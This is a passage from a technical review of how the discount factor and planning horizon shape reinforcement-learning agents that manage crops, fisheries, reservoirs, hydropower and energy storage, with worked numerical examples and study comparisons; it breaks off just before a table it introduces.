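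Three seasons is a short time in the life of an orchard, but simulating more seasons takes more computing time. A three-year jujube run takes about two seconds, and Solow and colleagues note that an algorithm may need millions of episodes to learn a good policy. A million such runs, one after another, would take about 23 days, and a million 30-year runs would take about 230 days at the same speed. Running simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Limits on computing time can therefore determine an agent's planning horizon without anyone deciding how much the later years matter.

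### A horizon stated in words

An agent based on a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) can also be told its planning horizon in an instruction. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to run farms in three crop simulators, including Cycles. Most tasks last a single season, but the longest is a 19-year rotation of corn and soybeans in which the model chooses a crop and planting week once a year.

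The instructions tell the model to maximise total revenue across the whole rotation, "not just this year". They also give the number of years remaining, crop prices, recent harvests and the state of the soil. The training reward adds up the revenue from each year and leaves out production costs.

Gui and colleagues scored each policy by its revenue. A score of 0 means the policy earned as much as planting corn every year in the earliest week, and 1 means it earned as much as a simple script that alternates the two crops, starting with the higher-priced one.

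| Policy | Score | Revenue over 19 years |
|---|---|---|
| Trained language model, with written reasoning | 1.07 | $29,826 |
| Trained language model, without reasoning | 1.07 | $29,834 |
| Alternating script | 1 | $28,555 |
| Conventional neural network trained with PPO | 0.99 | about $28,400 |
| Untrained language model, without reasoning | 0.54 | $20,451 |
| Untrained language model, with written reasoning | 0.16 | $13,752 |
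| Corn every year | 0 | $10,891 |

The untrained model was given the same instruction to think about the whole rotation, but it earned less than 70% as much as the trained one. Part of the gap may come from badly formatted answers, which the software replaces with a fallback action. Even so, telling this model to plan for 19 years was not enough to make it plan well.

The trained model's score doesn't show that it plans 19 years ahead, because a planner that optimized only for the next harvest might do almost as well. Growing corn continuously earns an average of $573 a year. In a sample run from Gui and colleagues, two soybean harvests earned $1,021 and $978, and corn planted after soybeans earned $1,592. With figures like these, the most profitable crop for the coming year is soybeans after corn and corn after soybeans, and that alternation also earns the most in the long run.

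In the sample run, the model chose corn after a soybean year on the grounds that corn "maximizes immediate gross revenue" and also benefits the rotation in the long run, so its answer fits both a short and a long horizon. None of the benchmark's eight settings changes the horizon in the instructions. Telling the trained model to maximise only this year's revenue, on a task where the short-term and long-term goals conflict, would show whether the wording affects its choices.

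Nineteen years is also a short time for soil to change. In the same sample, the soil holds about 96 times as much nitrogen in organic matter as in nitrate and ammonium, the forms that plants can readily take up. If the organic store shrank by 0.5% a year, it would lose only 9% over the whole rotation. That could be too little to affect the harvests much, and the reward doesn't count what remains after the last year.

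### Fishing quotas and tipping points

Fishery managers commonly set quotas once a year, so an agent that does the same has a long horizon even with a default γ. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used yearly steps for the agent that learned a near-optimal escapement. Their paper doesn't report the agent's γ, but any value close to 1 would give much the same result. For the fast-growing example stock, changing from no discounting to γ = 0.99 lowers the best escapement only from 500 to 487 tonnes.

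The agent was too cautious mainly when the stock was large, which seldom happened in the simulations.

The comparison with Argentine hake is even weaker evidence about time preference. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues took the agent they had trained on a simple simulated stock and gave it the hake records. Any rule that stops fishing below a fixed escapement would have closed the fishery once the stock fell far enough. The reward left out fishing costs and effects on other species.

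Their second task, an ecosystem drifting towards a tipping point, is a better test of patience. People benefit in proportion to the state of the ecosystem, while an environmental stress, such as rising temperature, increases every year. The manager can spend money to slow or reverse the increase, and doubling the effort quadruples the cost. The stress starts at 0.19 on the model's scale, and the ecosystem collapses when it reaches about 0.215. Without favourable random variation, the ecosystem then recovers only if the stress falls to 0.165.

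The comparison policy spends just enough each year to hold the stress on the ecosystem steady. This leaves the ecosystem so close to the collapse threshold that random shocks eventually push most runs over it, and the fixed spending is too low to bring them back. The trained agent spends more at the start to move the ecosystem away from the threshold. A few runs still collapse, but the agent usually restores them, and it abandons only 3 of 100.

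The early spending took about 200 years to pay off, and even at γ = 0.99 a benefit that far away keeps only 13% of its value. This suggests the agent had a γ very close to 1. However, part of the benefit may have arrived sooner, and an imperfectly trained agent can overspend by mistake.

### A thousand years of walleye

Alberta, Canada, uses a lottery to allocate licences to catch walleye, a freshwater fish, in about 30 lakes. Managers use net surveys to set the catch limits each year. In *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025) trained agents to set the share of the fish that anglers may take.

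Walleye populations depend heavily on rare bumper years. In the simulation, each year has a 2.5% chance of producing 10 to 30 times the usual number of young fish. Episodes last 1,000 years so that each contains about 25 bumper years. A policy's score is the undiscounted sum of its yearly results.

An agent trained on 1,000-year episodes doesn't necessarily plan 1,000 years ahead. The paper doesn't state the discount factor used in training. (Its γ, set to 0.6, represents aversion to uneven catches.) If the training used the common default of 0.99, the first 459 years would carry 99% of the weight.

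The researchers tried three goals. When the goal was the largest total catch, the agents scored about 250, and a simple rule with carefully tuned thresholds scored 253. Taking a constant 13% of the fish scored 237, and a rule based on the Canadian government's standard formula scored 229. The gaps between these scores are all smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about 25. When the goal favoured steady catches, nearly all the policies took a roughly constant share of the fish.

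Waiting made a large difference when only trophy fish, those more than ten years old, counted. An agent given both the total and average weight of the fish scored 127, compared with 96 for the next best policy. It avoided fishing after a bumper year, then took around three quarters of the catchable fish in a short burst once the young fish had grown. On average, the burst came 8 to 15 years after the bumper year.

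That strategy depends on the discount rate. At γ = 0.99, an agent that acts once a year has good reason to wait ten years for a trophy fish, but an agent that set weekly limits would have almost no reason to.

The trophy score also leaves out what anglers lose while fishing is stopped. Changing γ wouldn't express a preference for steady fishing, so Montealegre-Mora and colleagues made steady fishing a separate goal.

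The long episodes also remove most of the gain from fishing out the lake at the end. Under the constant-share policy, the catchable stock equals about 7.6 years of average catch. Taking all of it in the final year would raise the total catch by less than 1% over 1,000 years, but by 20% over 33 years, the length of Ermon and colleagues' halibut plan, which ends with a very large harvest. The walleye agents couldn't time a final harvest anyway, because their inputs didn't include the year.

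Rawat's test is the only one among the fishery studies that compares different values of γ (0 and 0.95) in the same fishery. If that stock follows the logistic curve, its growth rate is 0.4 per period, and with no fishing costs any γ above 0.71 would leave some fish in the water. The test therefore shows that ignoring the future completely is dangerous, but not that a typical value of γ is.

Shorter steps would change that conclusion. If the period is a year and the agent sets quotas every week, the threshold rises from 0.71 to about 0.9936. The default of 0.99 would then be low enough to empty the fishery.

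### The settings side by side

In the table, "not given" means that the paper doesn't state the γ used in training.

| Study | Decision | Step | γ | Episode or plan | Missing from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | Nitrogen for maize | Week | 0.99 | 1, 2 or 5 years | Pollution, soil left at the end |
| Turchetta and colleagues | Maize or soybeans | Year | 0.99 | About 18 years | Pollution, soil left at the end |
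| Solow and colleagues | Nutrients and water for jujube | Two weeks | Not given | 3 seasons | Input costs, later harvests |
| Gui and colleagues | Corn or soybeans | Year | Yearly revenues added up | 19 years | Production costs, soil left at the end |
| Lapeyrolerie and colleagues | Spending near a tipping point | Year | Not given | Over 200 years | Benefits after the run ends |
| Montealegre-Mora and colleagues | Walleye catch | Year | Not given; scored without discounting | 1,000 years | Fishing costs, other species |
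| Ermon and colleagues | Halibut quota | Year | 0.952 | 33 years | Fish left at the end |
| Rawat | Fish harvest | One period | 0 and 0.95 | 500 periods | Everything except profit |

The farm agents have shorter horizons than the fishery agents, mainly because they act more often and their simulations are shorter. None of the farm studies based its discount rate on how quickly soil or trees recover.

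All of these agents and plans were tested only in simulation. Turchetta and colleagues warn that the gap between simulation and reality is larger for crops than in most uses of reinforcement learning, and Gui and colleagues name trials on farms as the next step. Reinforcement learning has progressed further in greenhouses, where growers control the conditions. Turchetta and colleagues cite a greenhouse competition in which reinforcement learning strategies outperformed human experts, and another project that tested its results in real trials.

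A long horizon makes field testing harder. A grower can check a fertiliser agent's predictions against the next few harvests, but nobody can wait 200 years to find out whether early spending on an ecosystem was worthwhile. Raising γ or lengthening the episodes makes an agent depend more on how the simulator models slow processes, and that part of the simulator takes the longest to check.

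## How far ahead do water and energy controllers look?

A dam operator decides every day, and often every hour, how much water to release. But a drought can last for years, and a large reservoir may need several wet seasons to refill. An agent that acts this often and uses a common default for γ gives almost no weight to the later years of a drought.

Stored water doesn't grow the way fish stocks do, so saving it is worthwhile only if water will be scarcer later. An agent whose horizon ends before the next dry season has little reason to save any.

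### Agents that run reservoirs

In *Fill-and-Spill*, Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024) trace reinforcement learning for water systems back to 1996. In 2010, Castelletti and colleagues used fitted Q-iteration with decision trees for the daily operation of a reservoir in Italy.

Fitted Q-iteration works from a fixed set of records, each giving the reservoir's state, the release, the reward and the next day's state. In the first pass, regression trees learn to predict the reward from the state and the release. In each later pass, they learn to predict that reward plus γ times the best value the previous pass gave for the next day's state. Each pass extends the horizon by one day, so an agent trained for 30 passes looks only 30 days ahead, even at γ = 1.

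Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi applied newer, neural-network methods to Folsom Reservoir in California, which supplies water and power and protects Sacramento from floods. Their agents used monthly steps, γ = 0.99 and episodes of 780 months, or 65 years. This γ gives an effective horizon of 8.3 years, long enough to cover the drought of 1987 to 1992.

The reward adds the power generated and subtracts the square of any water shortage, so doubling a shortage quadruples the penalty. This gives the agent a reason to cut deliveries early in a drought to avoid a larger shortage later. The penalty for a shortage five years away is discounted to 55% of its full value. If the agent could store water for those five years without loss, it would do best to save water until today's shortage was 55% as large as the later one.

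The agent with the best overall score met 91% of demand over the 65 years, compared with 90% in actual operation. Its worst yearly shortfall was 63% of demand, compared with 70% in actual operation, and it generated slightly more power. A simple rule of always delivering as much of the demand as possible met 97%, but its worst yearly shortfall was 71%. Another agent with the same γ had an even larger worst yearly shortfall, 76%, so a long horizon didn't guarantee a good drought policy.

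The comparison with actual operation favours the agents, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same historical inflows. Flood rules also limit how much water anyone could carry over, whatever the value of γ. In the wet season, operators must keep up to 0.71 of the reservoir's 1.19 cubic kilometres empty.

Agents with daily steps have shorter horizons. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 52 years of records from Lake Como in Italy, with γ = 0.995 and one-year episodes. The reward penalises unmet demand, wasted water and levels that are too high or too low. On 13 other years of records, the agent did better than simple rules such as releasing a moving average of past demand, and was much better at avoiding overflows.

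A discount factor of 0.995 a day amounts to a discount rate of about 520% a year, but the resulting horizon of 200 days may be long enough for the lake. Its level can vary by only 1.75 metres in the simulation. With the outlets fully open and no inflow, the lake would fall from the top of that range almost to the bottom in under two weeks, so its operator couldn't save water for a drought several years away.

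In *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020) used a discount factor of 0.999, daily steps and one-year episodes for the Bansagar dam in India. They trained agents with three methods on data from 2012 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. Two of the methods did much better than a release schedule written by people.

The Bansagar reward gives credit for a high water level because more stored water makes more irrigation and power possible. The agent is therefore rewarded immediately for keeping water, which makes a short horizon less harmful. Flood damage is a reason to keep the level lower. In the simulator's formula, each extra metre of water near the top of the dam raises the damage by about 65%. Wang and colleagues note that filling the real reservoir early in the monsoon was implicated in severe floods downstream in 2016 and 2018.

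The table shows how much weight γ alone gives to later shortages at the three reservoirs.

| Reservoir | Step | γ | Effective horizon | Weight after 1 year | Weight after 5 years | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Como | Day | 0.995 | 200 days | 0.16 | 0.0001 | 1 year |
| Bansagar | Day | 0.999 | 2.7 years | 0.69 | 0.16 | 1 year |
| Folsom | Month | 0.99 | 8.3 years | 0.89 | 0.55 | 65 years |

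Raising γ would not by itself prepare the Como or Bansagar agent for a multi-year drought, because their episodes end after one year and neither reward includes a value for water left in storage for later years.

### The value of water left in the reservoir

Hydropower planners split this problem between two models long before anyone trained an agent. A long-term model covers several seasons or years and calculates the water value, which is the worth of one more unit of water kept for later. Planners state it per cubic metre or per megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity that the water could generate. A short-term model uses the water value as its end value, meaning the value of each unit of water left when its planning period ends. It releases water when electricity sells for more than the water value and holds it back otherwise, so it can account for droughts while planning only a day ahead.

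Suppose a utility has enough water in summer to generate 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and can sell any of that electricity now for $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh). In winter it must supply 100 GWh. Gas plants can provide up to 60 GWh at $50 per MWh, and every MWh of unmet demand costs $1,000. Rivers bring enough water to generate another 60 GWh in four winters out of five, but only 10 GWh in the fifth. Water left after the winter has no value.

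If the utility saves nothing, a dry winter leaves it 30 GWh short. Each MWh among the first 30 GWh saved is therefore worth $1,000 in a dry winter, when it prevents a blackout, and $50 in a wet one, when it replaces gas. The average is

0.2 × $1,000 + 0.8 × $50 = $240

The next 10 GWh of saved water only replace gas and are worth $50 per MWh. Any more saved water is useful only in a dry winter and is worth $10 per MWh or less. At a market price of $60 per MWh, the utility should keep 30 GWh and sell 70 GWh.

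Selling those 30 GWh as well would bring in $1.8 million now but add $7.2 million to the average cost of the winter. A planner who used only the average inflow, 50 GWh, would sell everything, because river water and gas would seem to cover the whole winter demand and saved water would seem to be worth $50.

If the winter shortage is half a year away, ordinary discount rates make little difference. At 2% a year, $240 is worth $238 today, and at 7% it is worth $232. But an agent with daily steps and γ = 0.99 would value it at only $39. That is below the market price, so the agent would sell all the water and run short one winter in five.

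### Stochastic dual dynamic programming

The calculation becomes much harder with many reservoirs, because the value of water in each depends on how full the others are. Ten reservoirs with 50 possible levels each have about 10¹⁷ combinations. Stochastic dual dynamic programming, which Pereira and Pinto introduced in 1991, calculates future costs only at the combinations of storage levels that its trial plans reach.

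The method relies on each extra unit of saved water being worth no more than the one before. A graph of future cost against storage then curves like the side of a bowl, and straight lines that touch it from below can approximate it. In the two-season example, with S as the water saved in GWh and costs in millions of dollars, the steps are:

1. Begin with no estimate of winter costs. Saved water seems worthless, so the trial plan sells everything and S = 0.
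2. Calculate the winter cost at S = 0. It is $2 million in a wet winter and $33 million in a dry one, or $8.2 million on average. One more GWh would reduce it by $0.24 million, which gives the line 8.2 − 0.24S.
3. Plan the summer again with this line as the estimate. The new plan saves 34.2 GWh, the point at which the estimated cost reaches zero.
4. Calculate the winter cost at S = 34.2. It is about $0.8 million, and one more GWh would save only $0.05 million. This gives another line, 2.5 − 0.05S.
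5. Plan again, using whichever line is higher at each value of S. The lines cross at 30 GWh, so the plan saves 30 and sells 70. The true winter cost there is $1 million, exactly as the lines predict, and the calculation stops.

The word "dual" refers to the slopes of these lines, which optimisation software calculates as a by-product of finding the cheapest plan. Each slope is the negative of a water value.

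A real model has many more periods. It simulates the current plan forward through several random sequences of inflows, then works backwards from the last period to the first, adding a line to each period's cost estimate. It repeats this until the estimates agree with the simulated costs. The last period still needs an end value, so planners commonly add years beyond the ones they care about.

Pearce, Khojaste and colleagues (2025) point out in *Baseline hydropower generation offer curves* that the method can stall. They cite a long-term planning problem for Brazil's power system in which a gap of nearly 22% remained between the estimated and simulated costs.

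Their own model takes a simpler route for the Waitaki catchment in New Zealand. It treats the whole catchment as one reservoir, with 51 storage levels, four inflow conditions and 52 weeks of the year, which makes 10,608 possible states. That is few enough to solve exactly. The model uses inflow records from 1948 to 2021 and minimises the average weekly cost over the long run, with no discounting. The value of each state satisfies

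future cost from this state = cost this week − long-run average cost + expected future cost from next week's state

Subtracting the average keeps the sum finite even when the discount factor γ is 1. The water value is how much the future cost falls when the reservoir holds one more block of water.

As in the two-season example, gas power costs $50 per MWh and unmet demand costs $1,000. In winter weeks with the lowest inflows, the best policy releases nothing through the turbine even when the reservoir is 80% full. Pearce and colleagues shrank the reservoir to about a third of its real capacity to make shortages more common. With no inflow and the turbine at full output, the model's reservoir would last less than six weeks, while the real one would last more than 16. The published water values therefore illustrate the method and aren't a guide to the real lakes.

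### Caution as a substitute for patience

Pearce and colleagues' model minimises average cost, so one terrible week counts the same as many slightly expensive weeks with the same total cost. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, instead minimised conditional value at risk, the average cost of only the worst outcomes. They solved the Waitaki problem for the most expensive half of outcomes and again for the most expensive tenth.

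As the objective became more risk-averse, the policy burned more gas and held back more water at storage levels where the original policy would have released it. Neither version discounts the future, so risk aversion alone conserved water, without any change in time preference.

Khojaste and colleagues didn't compare this effect with that of a lower discount rate, but the two-season example allows a comparison. The agent with daily steps and γ = 0.99 sold all its water because it valued the first 30 GWh at $39 per MWh. Raising γ to 0.9925 lifts that value to $61, just above the market price, so the agent keeps the 30 GWh. Leaving γ at 0.99 and planning for the worst 57% of winters also raises the value to $61, because the dry winter then gets a weight of 35% instead of 20%.

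Caution can make up for a low γ only when the worst outcome is a later shortage. If the worst outcome is a flood, a cautious operator keeps the reservoir lower and has less water for the dry season. In Mendelssohn's salmon model, caution raised the catch from low stocks. A lower discount rate wouldn't have had these effects, so a designer who relies on caution instead needs to know which disaster has the most weight in the calculation.

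The Waitaki objective also ranks individual weeks by cost, so it doesn't distinguish a two-month shortage from eight separate weeks of shortage, though the two-month shortage would probably do more harm. Khojaste and colleagues raise the same concern about consecutive power cuts and suggest limiting them directly, but tested those limits only on a system in which gas plants back up offshore wind.

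In 17-year simulations of that wind system, planning for the worst tenth of outcomes reduced unmet demand by 61% but raised total costs by 11%.

### A learned scheduler in Oregon

An agent can also replace the long-term model and leave daily scheduling to conventional software. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower*, using data from Portland General Electric. They combined hydropower from the utility's chain of three reservoirs in central Oregon with a much larger capacity of wind and solar power.

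Each day, one version of the agent sets end-of-day storage targets, and another sets water values. Optimisation software uses these targets or values to schedule the next day's electricity sales, then adjusts the turbines every five minutes as the wind and sunshine change. The agent's reward is the day's revenue minus penalties for delivering too little electricity.

The agent gets no direct reward for having enough water next season, so Chen and colleagues borrowed a rule from the utility's operators, who keep storage within a range that is low from November to January, rises until May, and stays high through the dry months. If storage leaves this range, the episode ends and the agent receives no reward for the rest of the year.

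The paper doesn't give γ, but the researchers kept most of the default settings of a software library that uses 0.99 for this algorithm. At that value, with daily steps, the penalty for leaving the range on 1 December would be equivalent to about 94 days' revenue. A horizon of 100 days is long enough to make this penalty effective, because the operators' range already accounts for the coming season.

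In the test year, the agent that set storage targets earned $326.0 million, 0.8% more than the utility's usual practice of aiming to end each day with as much water as it started with. The agent also kept storage above the lower limit all year, while under the usual practice storage fell below the limit twice and hadn't recovered from the second drop by the end of the year. The revenue figures don't include the value of the water left over, so they understate the agent's advantage.

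The agent that set water values earned 4.2% less than the usual practice. The scheduling software must meet a storage target, but it only compares a water value with the market price. If the value and the price are close, a small error can make the software release water instead of holding it. Chen and colleagues found that this agent's values fluctuated a lot and that storage sometimes ended far from where it should have been.

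These results come from one year of training data and one test year. When the researchers halved the wind and solar capacity, the agent with storage targets earned 1.9% less than the usual practice, which used more of the stored water. The operators' range also describes a single year, so it doesn't show how much extra water the agent should keep in case a second dry year follows.

### Wear in batteries and pumped storage

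Each charge shortens a battery's life slightly, but the owner pays for a replacement only years later. Salaorni and colleagues simulated a home with solar panels and a battery, in which an agent decides every hour how much energy to store, use or trade. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent's effective horizon is 100 hours, and a cost one month away is discounted to less than 0.1% of its value.

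The simulator gets around this by charging for wear as it happens:

wear charge = replacement cost × capacity lost / capacity lost over the battery's whole life

Replacing the battery costs €3,000. If the owner replaces it after it loses 20% of its capacity, each percentage point lost costs the agent €150 immediately. These charges add up to the full €3,000 over the battery's life, so the agent has an incentive to limit wear without looking years ahead. In tests on 28 household demand profiles, the agent earned more than fixed rules, though its results varied widely.

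Whoever sets the wear charge also chooses how much weight to give a distant replacement cost, whatever the agent's γ. The charge counts that cost in full, as if the owner's discount rate were zero. At 7% a year, a €3,000 bill due in ten years is worth about €1,525 today.

Pumped storage uses cheap electricity to pump water uphill, then releases the water later to generate electricity. The machinery wears faster when its output changes often. In *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Park and Kim (2026) trained an agent to adjust a pump's speed once a second. With γ = 0.99, the agent has an effective horizon of 100 seconds, while the wear it is meant to prevent builds up over years.

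Here too, the reward includes a penalty for wear at every step, which rises with sudden changes in power, movements of the vanes that control the water flow, and operation away from the pump's most efficient point. In simulated hours of normal operation, the agent reduced this wear index by 73% compared with a pump running at a fixed speed, but the average error in delivering the promised power rose from 0.19 to 0.30 megawatts. A conventional planner that was given the equations and planned 45 seconds ahead had more wear and a larger error than the agent.

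The index is a weighted sum of things likely to cause damage, and Kwon and colleagues didn't convert it into repair bills or years of service. Without that conversion, an owner can't tell whether the agent gives wear the right weight. The €150 charge for the battery is easier to check because an owner can compare it with the price of a new battery.

Some energy stores don't need a long planning horizon. *State Representation Matters in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klicks, Vržina and François-Lavet, 2026) simulates a small pumped-storage reservoir that trades electricity every hour and can empty in under six hours. An effective horizon of 100 hours covers many cycles of filling and emptying. The best agent still earned only 56% of the profit possible with perfect knowledge of future prices. It was trained on Belgian prices from 2007 to 2009 and tested on much more volatile prices from 2012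 to 2025. The simulator leaves out natural inflow and maintenance costs, so the agent has no reason to plan for droughts or wear.

### Irrigation above a falling aquifer

Irrigation agents face a slow process outside the field. Saikai, Peake and Chenu (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback*, trained an agent to water wheat at Goondiwindi, Australia. Each day it chooses between 0 and 40 millimetres of irrigation, based on the state of the crop, the water in five soil layers, and the rain and irrigation so far. In simulations of 2011 to 2020, it earned more than a conventional local rule every year, by up to 17%.

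The agent doesn't discount rewards (γ = 1), but its episodes end with the harvest and its inputs don't include groundwater. If a farmer used an agent like this above a shrinking aquifer, as in parts of the High Plains in the United States, the agent wouldn't account for how its irrigation lowers the water table for later seasons.

Training on longer episodes would help only if the simulator included the aquifer. A simpler remedy is to charge the agent for the water, as a hydropower scheduler does. In the earlier example of a small aquifer, taking one extra cubic metre raised later pumping costs by 50 cents in today's money at a 2% discount rate and by 14 cents at 7%. An irrigation of 30 millimetres uses 300 cubic metres per hectare, so the charge would be $150 per hectare at 2% or $42 at 7%. A single-season agent could account for this cost without changing its horizon.

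### Who controls the real dams?

None of these studies used a learned agent to control a working dam, battery or farm. Wang and colleagues hope to deploy theirs at Bansagar, and Chen and colleagues used a real utility's records, but both tested their agents only in simulation.

Conventional optimisation guides real operations in Brazil, where the national grid operator schedules hydropower with a chain of models. The long-term model uses stochastic dual dynamic programming and passes its estimates of future cost to models with shorter time steps. The results depend on the inflows, demand and shortage costs that people enter, and Brazil still had to ration electricity in 2001.

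People and public bodies also set limits that a reservoir agent would have to obey. At Folsom, the US Army Corps of Engineers and a regional flood control agency provide the rule for how full the reservoir may be at each time of year. In Oregon, the utility submits its own generation plan to the regional electricity market, which accepts it in full where possible. The utility pays a penalty if it delivers too little.

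Kwon and colleagues designed their pump controller so that the equipment could be certified without predicting everything its learning agent might do. A fixed controller, which engineers can audit, delivers the promised power, and the agent can change the pump's speed only within set limits. These limits protect the power supply from second to second, but they don't ensure that the agent weighs wear sensibly.

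Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi say that few practitioners have adopted methods like theirs, partly because the recommendations are hard to understand and justify. A water value is easier to defend because an operator can compare it with the price of gas and the cost of a blackout, and ask which dry years went into the calculation.

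## Why do engineers discount, and what are the alternatives?

Few of the agents described so far used a discount factor based on the fish, soil or water they manage. Many used a default near 0.99, which suits the learning algorithm. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the reason for discounting at a constant rate has historically been practical. Discounting solves real technical problems. Engineers can deal with most of them in other ways, but each alternative has a drawback when the resource changes slowly.

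### Finite sums, faster answers and less noise

A fishery has no natural end date, so without discounting, a policy that lands 80 tonnes a year and one that lands 100 both have an infinite total catch. Discounting makes the totals finite, which lets an algorithm rank them.

Discounting can also make an endless loss look acceptable by giving it a finite total. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting a "mathematical hack", gives an example with six positions in a row. An agent can stay near the start at a cost of 1 per step forever, or walk to the goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no further cost after that. With γ = 0.9, staying has a discounted cost of 10 and walking 11.4, so the agent never goes to the goal. With γ = 0.95, the discounted costs are 20 for staying and 13.1 for walking, so the agent walks to the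 goal.

A low γ also speeds up the calculation. Many planning algorithms refine their value estimates in repeated passes, much as fitted Q-iteration does. If the calculation is exact, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Cutting that error to 1% of its original size takes up to 90 passes at γ = 0.95, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999.

Random variation is another difficulty with discount factors (γ) close to 1. If rewards vary independently from step to step, the variance of their discounted sum is 1/(1−γ²) times the variance of a single reward, or about 50 times at γ = 0.99 and 500 times at 0.999. An action that adds one tonne to the next catch is worth the same in both cases, but the agent needs about ten times as many runs to detect the benefit at 0.999.

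Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested the effect on 15 simulated robot tasks with four common algorithms, measuring performance as the improvement over random actions. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduced performance in 53 of the 60 comparisons, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. The main exception was a swimming robot, for which two of the algorithms performed about eight times as well at 0.999. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, also found that the swimmer needs a carefully tuned γ and is very hard to train at the default of 0.99.

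Wan and colleagues explain that a high γ causes trouble for neural networks because every state's value includes the same large component, the average reward divided by 1−γ. If the average catch is 100 tonnes, this component is 10,000 tonnes at γ = 0.99 and 100,000 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.999, a 1% error in the network's estimates would be about 1,000 tonnes, which could hide the effect of any single quota.

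One remedy is reward centring, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change which policy is best. Wan and colleagues found that it improved or maintained performance in most tasks and made a high γ much less harmful, but didn't remove the problem. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) also reports that performance still declines in some tasks at large γ.

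### When a shorter horizon gives a better policy

A designer who cares about the distant future might still do better with an agent that plans for the near future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that when an agent estimates its model from limited data, the best γ for computing a policy can be lower than the γ used to judge it.

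Engineers discount to reduce overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in the data for real ones. When the discount factor γ is 0, the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so errors in its model of what happens next don't matter. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on the model. A problem with ten states and two actions has 1,024 possible policies, and for γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them could be best under some model. With only a few observations, the agent can easily choose a policy that looks best only because of errors in its model.

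Jiang and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss:

loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

Here γₑ is the discount factor used to judge the policy, γ is the one used for planning, and R is the largest possible reward. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be best at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state. The limit holds with probability 1−δ. The first term is the loss from planning with a γ below γₑ, and it disappears when the two are equal. The second is the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

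They then generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged every policy at γ = 0.99. Each data set contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions. On average, the best planning γ was between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose with the amount of data. Planning at 0.99 gave worse results, even though that was the γ used to judge the policies.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explained the effect differently, as a form of regularisation, which is any technique that discourages an algorithm from fitting noise. For a common learning algorithm, they proved that lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it high, scaling up the rewards and adding a penalty on the square of each estimated value. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to a penalty weight of about 0.021.

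In tests on simulated robots, a γ of about 0.99 worked best with 200,000 steps of experience, the most allowed, and lower values generally worked better with less data. The robots were scored without discounting. On small grid problems, L2 regularisation, a standard technique that penalises large parameters, helped about as much as lowering γ.

An agent trained with L2 regularisation isn't necessarily more patient, though. If the algorithm stores a separate value for every state and the data cover all states equally, the L2 penalty acts directly on those values, so an agent with a stated γ of 0.99 can behave as if its γ were 0.95. With neural networks, discounting and L2 regularisation have different effects, but a designer who reports only γ may still understate how short-sighted the agent is.

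### Poor models and scarce data

This argument might seem to favour short horizons for agents that manage nature, because ecological models are often poor and their data scarce. The Argentine hake record has 29 yearly entries, compared with 50 observations in the smallest data sets in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning researchers can usually generate millions of runs easily. Simulation doesn't make up for the scarce data on hake, though, because a million simulated years may all rely on one uncertain estimate of the fish's growth rate.

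However, in that experiment's random problems, each action led to one of five randomly chosen states. Its effects would usually fade within a few steps, so planning only a few steps ahead lost little. Overfishing a slow stock, by contrast, can reduce catches for decades.

A lower γ also biases the agent toward overharvesting. With no fishing costs, an agent with yearly steps and γ = 0.9 fishes out any stock whose growth rate is below 11%. If a stock's growth rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, this agent avoids overfitting its estimate of the rate only because it would empty the fishery whatever the estimate was.

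Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ helps more when the system that produced the data moves slowly from state to state, as a fish stock does. But it helps less when the data cover some states much better than others, and a fishery's records may include few years when the stock was near collapse or at full size.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning γ by cross-validation, which means computing a policy from part of the data and testing it on a model built from the rest. In their experiment this came close to the best fixed γ for each amount of data. But a 29-year record contains little information about consequences that take 50 years, so for a slow stock this method could select a γ that is too low.

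The horizon can also vary with the state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that plans further ahead where its model is more accurate, which made learning considerably more efficient. In a fishery, the model may be least accurate near collapse, where short-sighted planning does the most damage. When the growth rate is uncertain, it is safer to keep γ high and train the agent on many plausible rates.

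### Resting a field

A small example shows how much depends on γ. Suppose that resting a worn-out field for a year costs 100 in lost crops and raises every later year's income by 12. The later income is worth 12γ/(1−γ) today, so resting pays if

12γ/(1−γ) > 100, which gives γ > 100/112 = 0.893

This is the same as a discount rate below 12% a year. The table shows what the default γ = 0.99 implies if the agent acts more often and the extra income arrives at the end of each year.

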